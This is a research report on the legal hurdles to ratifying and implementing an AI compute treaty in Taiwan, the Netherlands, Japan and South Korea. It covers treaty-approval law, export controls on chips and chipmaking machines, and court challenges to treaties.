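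**Safeguards through third parties.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, partly under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues cite this as their model but wrongly say that Taiwan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan signed in 1968 and ratified in 1970, while it still held China's UN seat, and Beijing declared the signature and ratification void when it joined the treaty in 1992. The inspections therefore began while the UN still recognised Taiwan's government, and the IAEA continued them afterwards. An AI treaty would have to create such an arrangement from scratch, with China's agreement or at least its tolerance.

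The table's entries on what each model would allow in a chip factory are inferences. They assume that drafters would copy each model without adding new powers, except for the fishing entity model, whose inspection rules they would have to adapt from ships to buildings.

| Model | What it could verify | What it could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Whatever Taiwan and TSMC chose to show | Whether they had shown everything |
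| Customs territory | Reported chip exports, compared with importers' figures | How many chips the factory made or sold within Taiwan, because the WTO has no factory inspectors |
| Fishing entity | Machines, wafers and finished processors, with the same access as in member states | Anything behind a locked door, until Taiwanese law obliged TSMC to open it |
| Third-party safeguards | The same items, with seals and cameras between visits | Factories and machines that Taiwan had not declared |

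The nuclear model offers the most thorough checks, and American support makes it stronger. Taiwan worked secretly towards nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and the United States forced it to stop in 1988 after a Taiwanese scientist passed information to the CIA. Washington has comparable power over TSMC, which depends on American machines and design software, but China might not want to rely on American enforcement in Taiwan. The most workable option looks to be entity status, which would give Taiwan duties and a voice, combined with a separate safeguards agreement that sets out the inspections.

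### What must go to the Legislative Yuan

Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, has a single chamber of 113 members. Most governments deal with Taiwan through nominally unofficial offices. In agreements with the United States, for example, the American Institute in Taiwan signs for the United States and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office signs for Taiwan. Because of this arrangement, ministers could once argue that such agreements were not treaties.

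The constitutional court closed most of this gap in the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 329* (1993), holding that a treaty can be an agreement between institutions that the two governments have authorised. The Conclusion of Treaties Act of 2015 follows the same approach. Under Article 3, a written international agreement is a treaty if it meets any one of five tests:

- It has the title "treaty" or "convention".
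- It contains a clause on ratification, acceptance, approval or accession.
- It affects people's rights or duties.
- It concerns important national matters, such as defence, foreign affairs, finance or economic interests.
- It differs from domestic law or requires a change in it.

An agreement giving foreign inspectors access to TSMC would meet several of these tests, whatever its title and whichever office signed it. The Act makes an exception for agreements that have neither a treaty title nor a ratification clause, if a statute authorised them, the legislature consented in advance, or their content matches existing law. A promise to use existing licensing powers in a certain way might qualify. The legislature receives the text of such agreements for information only. If an agreement's status is unclear, the foreign ministry decides it with the justice ministry and the agency in charge,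 so the executive has the same advantage as in Japan and South Korea.

The agency that negotiated a treaty has 30 days after signature to send it to the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, which forwards it to the legislature. The Act sets no separate deadline for the cabinet to do so. Legislators can propose reservations to a multilateral treaty unless its text forbids them, and if they amend a bilateral treaty, the government has to renegotiate it. The Act also accounts for Taiwan's diplomatic isolation. If special circumstances prevent Taiwan from depositing an instrument of ratification, the president can promulgate the treaty directly and give it domestic force.

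Taiwan uses the same procedure to amend or withdraw from a treaty as to approve it. The MIRI council's power to change the rules would therefore be as much of a problem in Taiwan as in the Netherlands.

Taiwan must follow this procedure even in organisations it has joined under another name. In 2015, for example, its legislature voted to accept a WTO amendment on trade facilitation, according to Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

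### The 2013 services agreement with China

The Act does not cover agreements with China. The constitutional court had excluded them from its 1993 ruling, although the dispute before it arose from four agreements with a Chinese body. In June 2013 the two sides' semi-official negotiating bodies signed a trade agreement under which China would open 80 service sectors and Taiwan 64. President Ma Ying-jeou's party, the Kuomintang (KMT), held a majority in the legislature.

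The government said the agreement changed no statute, so the legislature only had to take note of it. Under public pressure, the political parties agreed to review it clause by clause, but the committee meetings ended in disorder. On 17 March 2014 the KMT legislator chairing the committee took about 30 seconds to announce that the time for review had run out and that the agreement could go to the full chamber. He relied on a three-month limit meant for executive regulations.

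Students occupied the chamber the next evening and stayed for more than three weeks, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. They left after the speaker, a KMT rival of Ma's, promised not to take the agreement further until the legislature had passed a law on supervising agreements with China. A year later, Focus Taiwan reported that the parties could not even agree to send such a bill to committee. The legislature never approved the services agreement.

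Ma had the votes to pass the agreement, though his government held that the law didn't require a vote. The attempt to avoid a proper review probably lost him the agreement. In a commentary published with the 1993 ruling, Wei-Sheng Hong lists the lack of clear rules as one cause of the occupation. The campaigner Lai Chung-chiang warned in the Taipei Times (2019) that the rules were still vague enough for the same thing to happen again. Later that year the legislature tightened them for political agreements with China. These now need the support of three-quarters of the members present, with at least three-quarters of all members attending, and then of more than half of all eligible voters in a referendum.

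An AI treaty could trigger this rule. The MIRI draft requires inspectors from both the United States and China to be physically present and to approve every training run large enough to be monitored. If Taipei had to negotiate with Beijing over admitting Chinese officials to its data centres, opponents would surely call the result a political agreement. An arrangement with the United States and an international inspectorate would more likely fall under the ordinary Act, which requires only a simple majority.

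### The 2026 agreements with the United States

The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) hold the majority in the legislature, while President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party governs. On 15 January 2026 Taiwan signed an investment memorandum with the United States that provides for $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in government-backed credit guarantees, in return for favourable tariffs on semiconductors and other goods. An Agreement on Reciprocal Trade followed on 12 February. It caps American tariffs on other Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and opens Taiwan further to American cars, beef and pork.

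Japan and South Korea never put their investment memoranda to a consent vote, but Taiwan's government has promised to send both of its documents to the legislature. This is consistent with an Act that defines treaties mainly by their content.

The opposition parties promised a strict review (Wang 2026, *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal*). The TPP complained that the cabinet had not briefed the legislature at any stage of the talks. The Act permits such briefings but does not require them. The KMT objected to a clause committing Taiwan to spend at least 3 percent of its GDP on defence. But sources told Chung and Ho (2026, *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12*) that both parties would probably approve the trade agreement and attach only non-binding resolutions. Both parties had just seen President Trump threaten South Korea over a similar delay.

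The review never started. The US Supreme Court's February ruling removed the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. Washington replaced them with a general tariff of 10 percent, below the average of 12.33 percent that Taiwan's exports would have faced under the agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). KMT members asked whether the agreement was still valid (Focus Taiwan, *KMT lawmakers urge clarity on U.S. tariff agreement ahead of Premier's report*). Premier Cho Jung-tai reported to the legislature on 3 March without submitting the agreement's text.

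In October Cho said he would submit both documents only after the United States had finished a new tariff investigation (聯合新聞網, *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART*). The American report of 25 November proposed a 15 percent tariff for Taiwan, with hearings from 25 January 2027 (聯合新聞網, *美產能過剩301稅率15％不疊加*). On 26 November the vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, again said that the documents would have to wait (Newtalk, 2026). More than nine months after signature, the legislature had not voted on either agreement because the cabinet had not submitted them. The opposition parties were urging the government to respond to the tariffs quickly and not let the local elections delay it (應, 2026, *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告*).

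Parts of the deal went ahead anyway. The United States has been lowering some tariffs since May, and by October TSMC had announced $265 billion of investment in the United States, some of it before Trump returned to office. Taiwan can't cut its tariff on American cars until the trade agreement enters into force and the legislature amends the tariff law. An AI treaty might also be carried out in parts, with TSMC voluntarily sharing production figures long before the legislature could vote on compulsory inspections.

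That vote could be hard to win. The legislature passed the 2026 budget only in August, after a record delay, according to a headline published alongside Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Legislature approves 3 opposition-backed referendum proposals* (2026). A week later, the opposition majority moved to condemn Premier Cho for refusing to countersign a savings law the legislature had passed, according to Focus Taiwan's *Opposition fast‑tracks condemnation motion against premier* (2026). If the opposition rewrote an inspection bill, he might refuse to countersign that too.

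### Where the veto point moves

Of the four routes, only a unilateral declaration clearly avoids the Conclusion of Treaties Act, because it is not an agreement with anyone. The president could probably issue one without a vote, but could not use it to force TSMC to admit inspectors or hand over records, since Taiwanese law requires a statute for rules on people's rights and duties. Unless TSMC cooperated voluntarily, the legislature could therefore block implementation by refusing to pass that statute. Voluntary cooperation would let Taiwan take part without any vote, but TSMC could end it at any time.

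The other routes would normally go through the legislature, and relying on the United States could add a veto point in Washington. Taiwan's finance minister said in November that a measure to relieve companies of double taxation in Taiwan and the United States had passed the US House of Representatives but was still waiting in the Senate. A legislator questioning her blamed a single senator, Rand Paul, for the delay, according to 聯合新聞網. A safeguards agreement that needed action by Congress could be delayed in the same way.

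None of these arrangements produces a ratification that could count toward the treaty's entry into force, as those of the other chipmaking states could. Drafters could instead make entry into force depend on an event, such as the technical body confirming that inspections have begun at factories making most of the world's AI processors. China could accept that wording more easily because it does not mention Taiwan. If the inspections needed a Taiwanese statute, the Legislative Yuan could still block the treaty's entry into force by refusing to pass one.

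## Which export-control laws would have to change before ratification?

An AI treaty's export restrictions would require few changes to the law, because ministers in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can already restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Obligations inside each country, such as admitting inspectors or limiting production, would almost certainly need new acts of parliament. A parliament's approval of the treaty would not necessarily give its government the powers to carry them out. Japan's government normally waits for implementing legislation before it ratifies a treaty, which has delayed ratification by as much as fourteen years.

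### What ministers can already restrict

Export controls usually rest on an act of parliament that lets ministers list the goods that need a licence. Officials then approve or refuse each sale. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) surveyed the laws that American allies had in force in March 2025 and found that all three governments could add advanced chips and chipmaking machines to their lists without waiting for the older international export-control groups. The most relevant of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia.

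The Dutch rules are in the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a ministerial regulation published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. Exporting the listed machines, or the software, technology and special parts for them, requires a licence from the minister, who expected only about 20 applications a year. She signed the regulation on 23 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September without a vote in parliament. The decree she relied on also allows an outright ban.

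Her successors have changed the list several times. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended it in September 2024 and was published four days after the minister signed it. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection equipment and some design software from April 2025. That November, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed the items that the EU had just put on its common list. ASML's more precise DUV machines are now on the EU list, while the somewhat less precise ones remain on the Dutch list. The Dutch government can tighten its own list alone, but it can no longer lift controls on the more precise machines.

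Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 to restrict exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Article 48 of the act covers goods and Article 25 covers technology. The government announced the restrictions in March 2023, and the ministerial ordinance took effect in July. According to CSIS, Japan added more chip technology to its controls in September 2024 and proposed adding another 21 items in January 2025. Since October 2025 it has also checked more exports of unlisted goods that could end up in conventional weapons.

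South Korea's Foreign Trade Act used to allow controls only on items that the established international groups had agreed on. In August 2024 the National Assembly amended Article 19 to include "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". CSIS says this could cover arrangements among a few states, like the one between the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. An AI treaty would very likely qualify too, so the trade ministry could probably list high-bandwidth memory without a new act. By March 2025 the ministry had not used the power for advanced chip technology.

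Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act works in a similar way, and its government already requires licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment bound for China.

Even a short delay in using these powers can give buyers time to stockpile equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their 2023 controls four to six months before they took effect, and Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. A state that expected to stay outside an AI treaty would have the same reason to buy early. The chipmaking states would therefore do best to start refusing licences at signature, under their existing laws.

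### Powers that depend on a treaty

A binding treaty would also let ministers use powers they rarely need for ordinary export controls. Article 48 of the Japanese act allows the government to require approval for exports when necessary to carry out a treaty Japan has concluded. Article 25 has a similar clause for services, and that clause also covers contributions to international peace efforts. Since 2022, Japan has used the act to ban the supply of accounting and consulting services to Russia.

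South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict or ban exports to carry out treaty duties on international peace and security. Dutch sanctions law lets the government regulate trade and services for a similar purpose, within the limits of EU law.

The drafters could make these powers easier to use by stating in the treaty that its export-control obligations protect international peace and security. But that statement could also lead the EU to treat the treaty as security policy rather than trade policy, which would require a unanimous vote instead of a majority.

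### Servicing, staff and research

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a treaty might ban companies from servicing machines in states outside it. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and that without ASML's maintenance the factories' output of working chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales alone would take years to have much effect on them.

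Governments are already arguing about servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines, after which the United States would enforce its own rules on them. It could also stop ASML from servicing machines in China. The Dutch government has rejected the bill. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would not be dictated to. He objected to the scope of the restrictions and to Washington imposing them, but did not claim that Dutch law prevented a servicing ban.

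Dutch ministers can already stop much of this work. The regulation covers special parts and the technology needed to use a listed machine, and EU export law defines "use" to include maintenance and repair. The 2025 extension also covers equipment that would increase the output of certain DUV machines by 1 percent. CSIS mentions an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its systems in China and supply spare parts.

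Existing export-control laws leave a gap for labour. An engineer already in China who repairs a machine without importing controlled parts or technology may need no licence, because the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean systems restrict services only in connection with weapons of mass destruction and, in the EU, some military uses. To close the gap, Japan could probably use the treaty clause in Article 25. The Netherlands might be able to use sanctions rules, but passing an act would be safer, and the same is probably true of South Korea.

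Controls on people are weaker still. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they handle only uncontrolled foreign goods. CSIS found no equivalent in the allied countries' export-control laws, though some restrict staff or companies by other means. Taiwan reviews trips to China by employees who work with core technologies. South Korea's separate industrial technology law requires companies to get approval to export any of 76 listed technologies. In 2023 the Dutch government considered screening foreign doctoral students in technical subjects.

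Export-control laws would be little help in banning domestic AI research, because they govern technology that leaves the country and generally exempt basic scientific research. A ban would need a statute with criminal penalties, and in Japan and South Korea that statute would also have to respect the constitutional protection of academic freedom.

### Duties inside the country

The Dutch regulation, like the EU's, covers only goods that leave the EU, so it does not affect what a company makes at home or sells within the EU. The Japanese and Korean laws likewise deal with trade across borders, and none of the three lets a minister ration chip production. The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets ministers intervene in companies, as they did at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. But its purpose is to keep essential goods available in an emergency, and a treaty would require the minister to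 reduce their supply.

Licence applications give governments some of the information they would need for a register. The Dutch form lists the recipient, the end user and the final destination, so officials can work out where exported machines went. Officials would still need new reporting duties to find the chips in domestic data centres. Japan's trade ministry already inspects exporters, but that does not give foreign inspectors a right to enter Tokyo Electron's factories.

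Companies can also avoid export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by legally making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. The United States addresses this with its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. None of the chipmaking states has a real equivalent. In December 2024 the United States used the rule to restrict South Korean high-bandwidth memory, and it could use the rule to enforce some of a treaty's export duties if South Korea were slow to act.

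The table shows what each duty would probably require. "Existing power" means that officials only have to decide licence applications differently, "regulation" means that ministers must issue a new rule, and "act" means that parliament must pass a law. The entries are inferences from the laws described above, and EU law may prevent the Dutch government from making some of these decisions itself.

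| Treaty duty | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse exports of goods already listed | Existing power | Existing power | Existing power |
| Control more machines or chips | Regulation | Regulation | Regulation |
| Ban servicing abroad | Regulation for parts and technology, probably an act for labour | Regulation, if the treaty clause applies | Regulation for parts and technology, probably an act for labour |
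| Register chips in data centres | Act | Act | Act |
| Admit foreign inspectors to factories | Act | Act | Act |
| Limit domestic chip production | Act | Act | Act |
| Stop citizens from working for foreign chipmakers | Act | Probably an act | Act, beyond the listed technologies |
| Ban some AI research | Act | Act | Act |

### Why Japan passes the law first

Article 98 of the Japanese Constitution, which Japan quotes in its reply to the Council of Europe, requires the country to faithfully observe the treaties it concludes. The government takes this to mean that it should be able to perform every duty from the day a treaty binds Japan, so it normally gets the implementing legislation through the Diet before depositing its instrument of ratification.

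Two treaties on crime show how long this can take.

| Treaty | Japan signed | Diet approved | Implementing act | Japan ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime | December 2000 | May 2003 | June 2017 | July 2017 |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | November 2001 | April 2004 | June 2011 | July 2012 |

The organised-crime convention requires states to punish either agreements to commit serious crimes or participation in a criminal group. Japan's government concluded it needed a new offence of conspiracy. Lawyers' associations and opposition parties feared that the police would use it against people who had not yet done anything. They also argued that existing laws were enough for ratification. Three bills lapsed between 2003 and 2009 when prime ministers dissolved the lower house. The act that passed in 2017 covered 277 offences, down from more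 than 600 in earlier versions.

The cybercrime convention was much less controversial, but the government had put its implementing rules in the same bill as the conspiracy offence. The Diet passed the rules only after ministers moved them to a separate bill in 2011. An AI treaty could face the same problem if the government combined inspections of chip factories, which many members might accept, with a criminal ban on research.

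Both conventions entered into force without Japan, the organised-crime convention in 2003 and the cybercrime convention in 2004. If Japan's ratification had been required, the organised-crime convention would not have entered into force until 2017.

Japan can also act quickly. In the spring of 1995, within weeks of the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the Diet passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which included letting international officials inspect private plants. Japan ratified the convention that September. The attack gave legislators an obvious reason to hurry, and a serious AI accident might do the same.

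### When the law is the harder vote

Article 59 of Japan's Constitution makes it much harder for the lower house to overrule the upper house on an ordinary bill than on a treaty. If the upper house rejects a bill, the lower house must pass it again with two-thirds of the members present. If the upper house does not vote within 60 days, the lower house can treat the delay as a rejection, but it still needs the same two-thirds to pass the bill.

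With all 465 members of Japan's lower house present, 233 votes would be enough to approve an AI treaty, but overriding the upper house on the inspection law would take 310. A government with 250 seats could win the Diet's approval for the treaty and still be unable to ratify it. The upper house could use this to demand changes to the law that would still let Japan comply with the treaty, such as stronger protection for trade secrets.

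Japan's lower house has rarely used its power to override the upper house. In November 2007, Japanese ships had to stop refuelling allied vessels in the Indian Ocean because the law permitting the mission had expired and the opposition controlled the upper house. In January 2008, the lower house overrode the upper house's rejection of a replacement law, the first time it had done so on a bill in more than fifty years.

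Article 59 does not explain the delays over the two crime treaties. The governing coalition controlled both houses until mid-2007 and had two-thirds of the lower house from 2005 to 2009. It could have forced the conspiracy bill through but did not think it worth the political damage. The same may be true of an AI treaty. The coalition won more than two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026, so it could override the opposition majority in the upper house. It may not need to, because the upper house passed the revised economic security law in June.

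Drafters could reduce the risk by delaying the inspection requirement. If it took effect two years after the treaty entered into force, Japan could ratify before passing the necessary law without being in immediate breach. Cautious officials in Tokyo might still insist on passing the law first. A treaty with only export duties would avoid most of the problem, because Japan could carry them out by regulation.

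### Do the Netherlands and South Korea have the same gap?

In the Dutch Parliament, the treaty and the implementing law normally each need a simple majority in both chambers. The Senate can reject either, and the lower house cannot override it. If the two-thirds rule applies, the treaty becomes harder to pass than the implementing law, which usually still needs only a simple majority.

The Netherlands also has more flexibility than Japan to ratify first and legislate later. According to the Dutch reply to the Council of Europe, the responsible ministry assesses whether legislation is needed before a treaty enters into force, which may be long after ratification. The Netherlands ratified the Statute of the International Criminal Court in July 2001 and passed its main implementing act in June 2002, days before the Statute entered into force. The government could do the same with an AI treaty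 if other states were still ratifying. But if the Netherlands were the last required state, its ratification would start the waiting period before the treaty entered into force, and parliament might have only weeks to pass the inspection law.

Some provisions might not need a Dutch law. Under Article 94 of the Constitution, treaty provisions that bind everyone take precedence over conflicting statutes. A precisely worded ban on exporting a particular machine could therefore apply directly, but a general duty to cooperate with inspectors would be too vague.

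In South Korea, the treaty and the bill need the same majority, but the bill must also pass an extra review. After the committee responsible for its subject approves it, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks its wording and its consistency with other laws. Members have often used this review to delay bills they oppose. If the review takes longer than 60 days without good reason, three-fifths of the first committee's members can ask the Speaker to send the bill to the plenary. A president with a narrow majority could therefore win the vote on an AI treaty but wait months longer for the inspection law.

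## Can courts stop or undo the approval of a treaty?

Courts in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are unlikely to stop an AI treaty. Opponents of trade and defence treaties have sued in all three countries, but their best-known cases did not prevent or undo ratification. Judges have had more influence over what ministers do under a treaty or export rule that already applies. The EU's Court of Justice is more likely to delay a treaty, because it can give an opinion before the EU joins.

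A lawsuit's chances depend on whether a court may compare the treaty's content with the constitution, whether it may check how parliament approved the treaty, and who may sue.

| | Review of the treaty's content | Review of the approval procedure | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, but a highly political treaty fails only if it is obviously unconstitutional | Possible, though the Supreme Court has deferred to the Diet | People or companies whose own rights are in dispute |
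| South Korea | Yes, as with a statute | Yes, but the Constitutional Court has left a flawed committee vote standing | People or companies whose basic rights the treaty affects, and state bodies defending their powers |
| Netherlands | No | No | Nobody on constitutional grounds, but companies and campaign groups can challenge how ministers carry the treaty out |

### Japan's Sunagawa judgment

The leading Japanese case began in 1957, when protesters entered a US air base at Sunagawa, near Tokyo. Prosecutors charged seven of them under a special law protecting American bases. The law allowed up to a year in prison, while the ordinary offence of entering a forbidden place carried only a short detention or a minor fine. In March 1959 the Tokyo District Court acquitted them. It held that the presence of American troops violated Article 9 of the Constitution, which renounces war and bans "war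 potential", so the heavier penalty had no valid basis.

Japan's Supreme Court quashed the acquittals that December. Its *Judgment upon case of the so-called "SUNAKAWA CASE"* described the security treaty with the United States as highly political and vital to the country's existence, and held that courts could not review such a treaty unless it was "obviously unconstitutional and void". Otherwise, the Cabinet, the Diet and ultimately the people were to judge its constitutionality. The Court did look briefly at the treaty's content, and concluded that Article 9 restricts forces under Japan's own command, which did not include the American troops.

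In *Treaties and the Constitution*, Sato (1968) reads the judgment as leaving treaties that are less political open to ordinary review. This matched the government's position that treaties rank below the Constitution because they are easier to conclude than the Constitution is to amend. An AI treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would resemble the security treaty, while one that looked like a deal over export markets would be more open to review. Even if a challenge succeeded, Sato explains, the court could only take away the treaty's force inside Japan. Japan would still owe its obligations to the other parties, and the government would have to resolve the conflict.

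The Sunagawa case also concerned whether the government could set the detailed rules for the American bases without seeking the Diet's approval. It had done so in an Administrative Agreement signed in February 1952. The Supreme Court accepted this because the Diet had already approved the security treaty that the agreement carried out. It also noted that both houses had rejected resolutions demanding a separate approval vote. That reasoning would make it hard to challenge the Cabinet for lowering an AI treaty's computing limit by executive agreement. Challengers might do better if a house of the Diet had formally demanded a vote and the Cabinet had ignored it. The opposition now has enough seats to pass such a resolution in the upper house.

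Declassified American telegrams have since damaged the judgment's reputation. According to an editorial in The Japan Times, the US ambassador urged Japan's foreign minister to take the case straight to the Supreme Court. The chief justice then told the ambassador privately that the case would have priority. Japanese judges are nonetheless still as reluctant to rule on treaties.

### Who can sue in Japan

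Japanese courts review laws and treaties only in concrete legal disputes. In 1952 a Socialist politician asked the Supreme Court to declare the new National Police Reserve unconstitutional, and the court dismissed his suit because it involved no such dispute.

The same requirement helped defeat a suit against the Trans-Pacific Partnership. More than 1,000 people, including farmers and medical workers, argued that the agreement would make food less safe and medicines more expensive. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the Tokyo District Court ruled that concluding treaties is a matter for the executive and that a civil suit cannot stop it. The presiding judge said the agreement had only hurt the plaintiffs' feelings and not infringed any specific right.

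Plaintiffs with a measurable loss may at least win compensation. About 3,400 people living near Futenma, a US Marine Corps base in Okinawa, sued over aircraft noise. The trial court awarded them about 2.4 billion yen, which the appeal court reduced to 2.1 billion. Both courts refused to halt the flights, because the Japanese state cannot restrict what the American military does. They also refused to declare the agreement that provides the base unconstitutional. The Supreme Court let those refusals stand in July 2020, according to Jiji Press' *飛行差し止め認めず確定 第2次普天間爆音訴訟* (2020). Claims for damages over a policy itself are harder to win. In May 2022 the Tokyo High Court rejected one over the 2015 security laws and the cabinet decision that preceded them, according to a summary from the court.

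Tokyo Electron would be a more credible plaintiff than a protester, since refusing it an export licence would directly affect its business. It could also cite a 1969 case in which the organisers of a Japanese trade exhibition in China sued because the trade ministry had refused to license some of their exhibits. The ministry was following COCOM, an informal Western arrangement that restricted exports to communist countries. The Tokyo District Court held the refusal unlawful because the export law of the time allowed restrictions only for economic reasons, but it awarded no damages because it found that the officials had not been negligent.

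The Diet has since added security grounds to the export law, and Article 48 now also covers measures needed to carry out a treaty. Tokyo Electron would therefore have little chance of overturning an export refusal that an AI treaty clearly required. It would have a better argument if the refusal were based on an informal understanding, because the ministry could then rely only on its ordinary powers under the export law.

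### Challenges in Korea's Constitutional Court

South Korea's Constitutional Court can review treaties because they have the same effect as domestic law. Six of its nine justices must agree to strike one down. A challenge can reach the court in several ways:

- An ordinary court can refer a treaty provision that affects a case before it.
- A person or company can file a constitutional complaint, claiming that the treaty infringes their basic rights.
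- A state body can claim that another has interfered with its powers.

The court has been willing to disregard a treaty's title when deciding whether it needed the National Assembly's consent. In 1999 it ruled on the agreement on the status of American troops in Korea, which an ordinary court had referred to it. It held that the agreement had required the Assembly's consent, even though the government had called it an "agreement" rather than a treaty. The Assembly had consented, so the court let the agreement stand.

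Complaints from citizens usually fail because the treaty does not affect their own basic rights. In February 2012 a lawyer challenged KORUS, South Korea's trade agreement with the United States, claiming that it changed the scope of legislative and judicial power. The Constitutional Court of Korea dismissed his complaint 21 months later because it found no possibility that the agreement violated basic rights, including equality and the right to a referendum (*Korea-U.S. FTA and the Right to National Referendum*, 2013).

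Residents of Seongju, where the United States has stationed a missile-defence system called THAAD, have also failed in court. In 2023 the court unanimously dismissed their complaint against the defence treaty and troop agreement under which THAAD was deployed, as The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Constitutional Complaint on 'Unconstitutionality of US Providing THAAD Site'* reports. In 2024 it dismissed a complaint about the deployment itself, reasoning that a defensive system did not threaten the residents' basic rights.

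In 2005 a group of Assembly members also sued, arguing that the president had bypassed the Assembly by making side agreements on rice imports without its consent. The court dismissed their case in 2007. It held that the power to consent belongs to the Assembly as a whole, so individual members cannot defend it in court. It also held that the president could not infringe the members' own right to deliberate and vote, because they exercise that right within the Assembly. This ruling is why the opposition could not force a consent vote on the 2025 investment memorandum. The Assembly could presumably sue in its own name if a majority agreed, but that is realistic only when the president's party is in the minority.

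Members had slightly more success over a dispute within the Assembly. On 18 December 2008, 11 governing-party members of the 29-member foreign affairs committee met to take up the KORUS bill and kept the opposition out of the room. Seven opposition members petitioned the Constitutional Court. *Constitutional Court nods disputed Korea-US FTA bill* (Park, 2010) reports that the court found procedural errors but left the bill valid. The ruling took two years, and the Assembly could have voted on the bill while the case was pending. If a majority pushed an AI treaty through committee in the same way, the court might criticise the procedure without undoing the vote.

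### Could SK hynix claim an infringed right?

A chip company would find it easier than most citizens to get a full hearing. The Korean Constitution protects property and the freedom to choose an occupation, which includes running a business. Companies can rely on both rights, and a cap on high-bandwidth memory would restrict SK hynix directly.

Winning would be much harder. Article 37 allows statutes to restrict basic rights where necessary for national security, public order or public welfare, as long as they leave the essence of the right intact. In 2001 the court rejected a complaint by fishermen against a fisheries agreement with Japan because it did not consider the agreement markedly unbalanced.

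The closest parallel is the closure of the Kaesong industrial park in North Korea, where more than a hundred South Korean companies had factories. Seoul shut the park in February 2016 after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and launched a long-range rocket. The companies complained that the closure violated their property rights and freedom to do business. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint, ruling that the government could impose these losses to put pressure on North Korea over its nuclear programme. A memory cap adopted for international security would probably survive a similar complaint, especially if SK hynix could still sell to other treaty members.

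On 27 February 2026 the Assembly allowed constitutional complaints against court judgments for the first time, which also gave companies a new way to challenge how officials apply the law. Yun (2026) calls the change a watershed in *Bringing the Courts to the Constitution*. The judgment must be final. According to LexBlog, the grounds for a complaint include a violation of due process or of the Constitutional Court's precedents.

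GC Biopharma, a vaccine maker, is already using the new procedure. It lost in the Supreme Court over penalties for collusion in a vaccine tender, and in April the Constitutional Court sent its complaint to the full bench (Financial News (2026)). SK hynix could similarly challenge an export-licence refusal in the ordinary courts and then go to the Constitutional Court. The case could last years, but during that time Korea would remain bound by the treaty, and the refusal would stand unless a court suspended it.

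### What Dutch courts may not review

Article 120 of the Dutch Constitution forbids courts from reviewing whether acts of parliament and treaties are constitutional. Besselink and Claes (2016) trace the ban to an 1848 clause declaring statutes "inviolable". The ban covers procedure as well as content. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to check whether parliament had properly passed an act that affected a former member's pension. If the lower house decided that an AI treaty did not need a two-thirds majority, opponents could not ask a court to overrule that decision.

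Dutch judges are also unwilling to intervene before parliament has decided. In 2012 Geert Wilders's Freedom Party asked a court in The Hague to stop the Netherlands from joining the eurozone's permanent rescue fund before that year's election. The court refused because the decision belonged to the government and parliament.

Dutch politicians have tried to lift the ban on constitutional review. A bill introduced in 2002 would have let courts check acts of parliament against certain basic rights. It passed both chambers once but never completed the required second reading, and the lower house declared it lapsed in 2018. The coalition that took office in 2024 promised to lift the ban and create a constitutional court, but it collapsed in June 2025. Any new attempt would have to start the slow amendment procedure again, so it would come too late for a treaty submitted in the next year or two.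 Even if a reform let courts review only acts of parliament, and not treaties themselves, opponents of a treaty might be able to challenge the act approving it.

### What Article 94 lets Dutch courts do

Dutch courts cannot set aside a treaty. However, Article 94 of the constitution requires them to set aside any Dutch law, even an act of parliament, that conflicts with a treaty provision that binds everyone. A provision binds everyone if it creates rights or duties for people and companies without further legislation. Judges decide which provisions qualify, and they need not follow the government's opinion.

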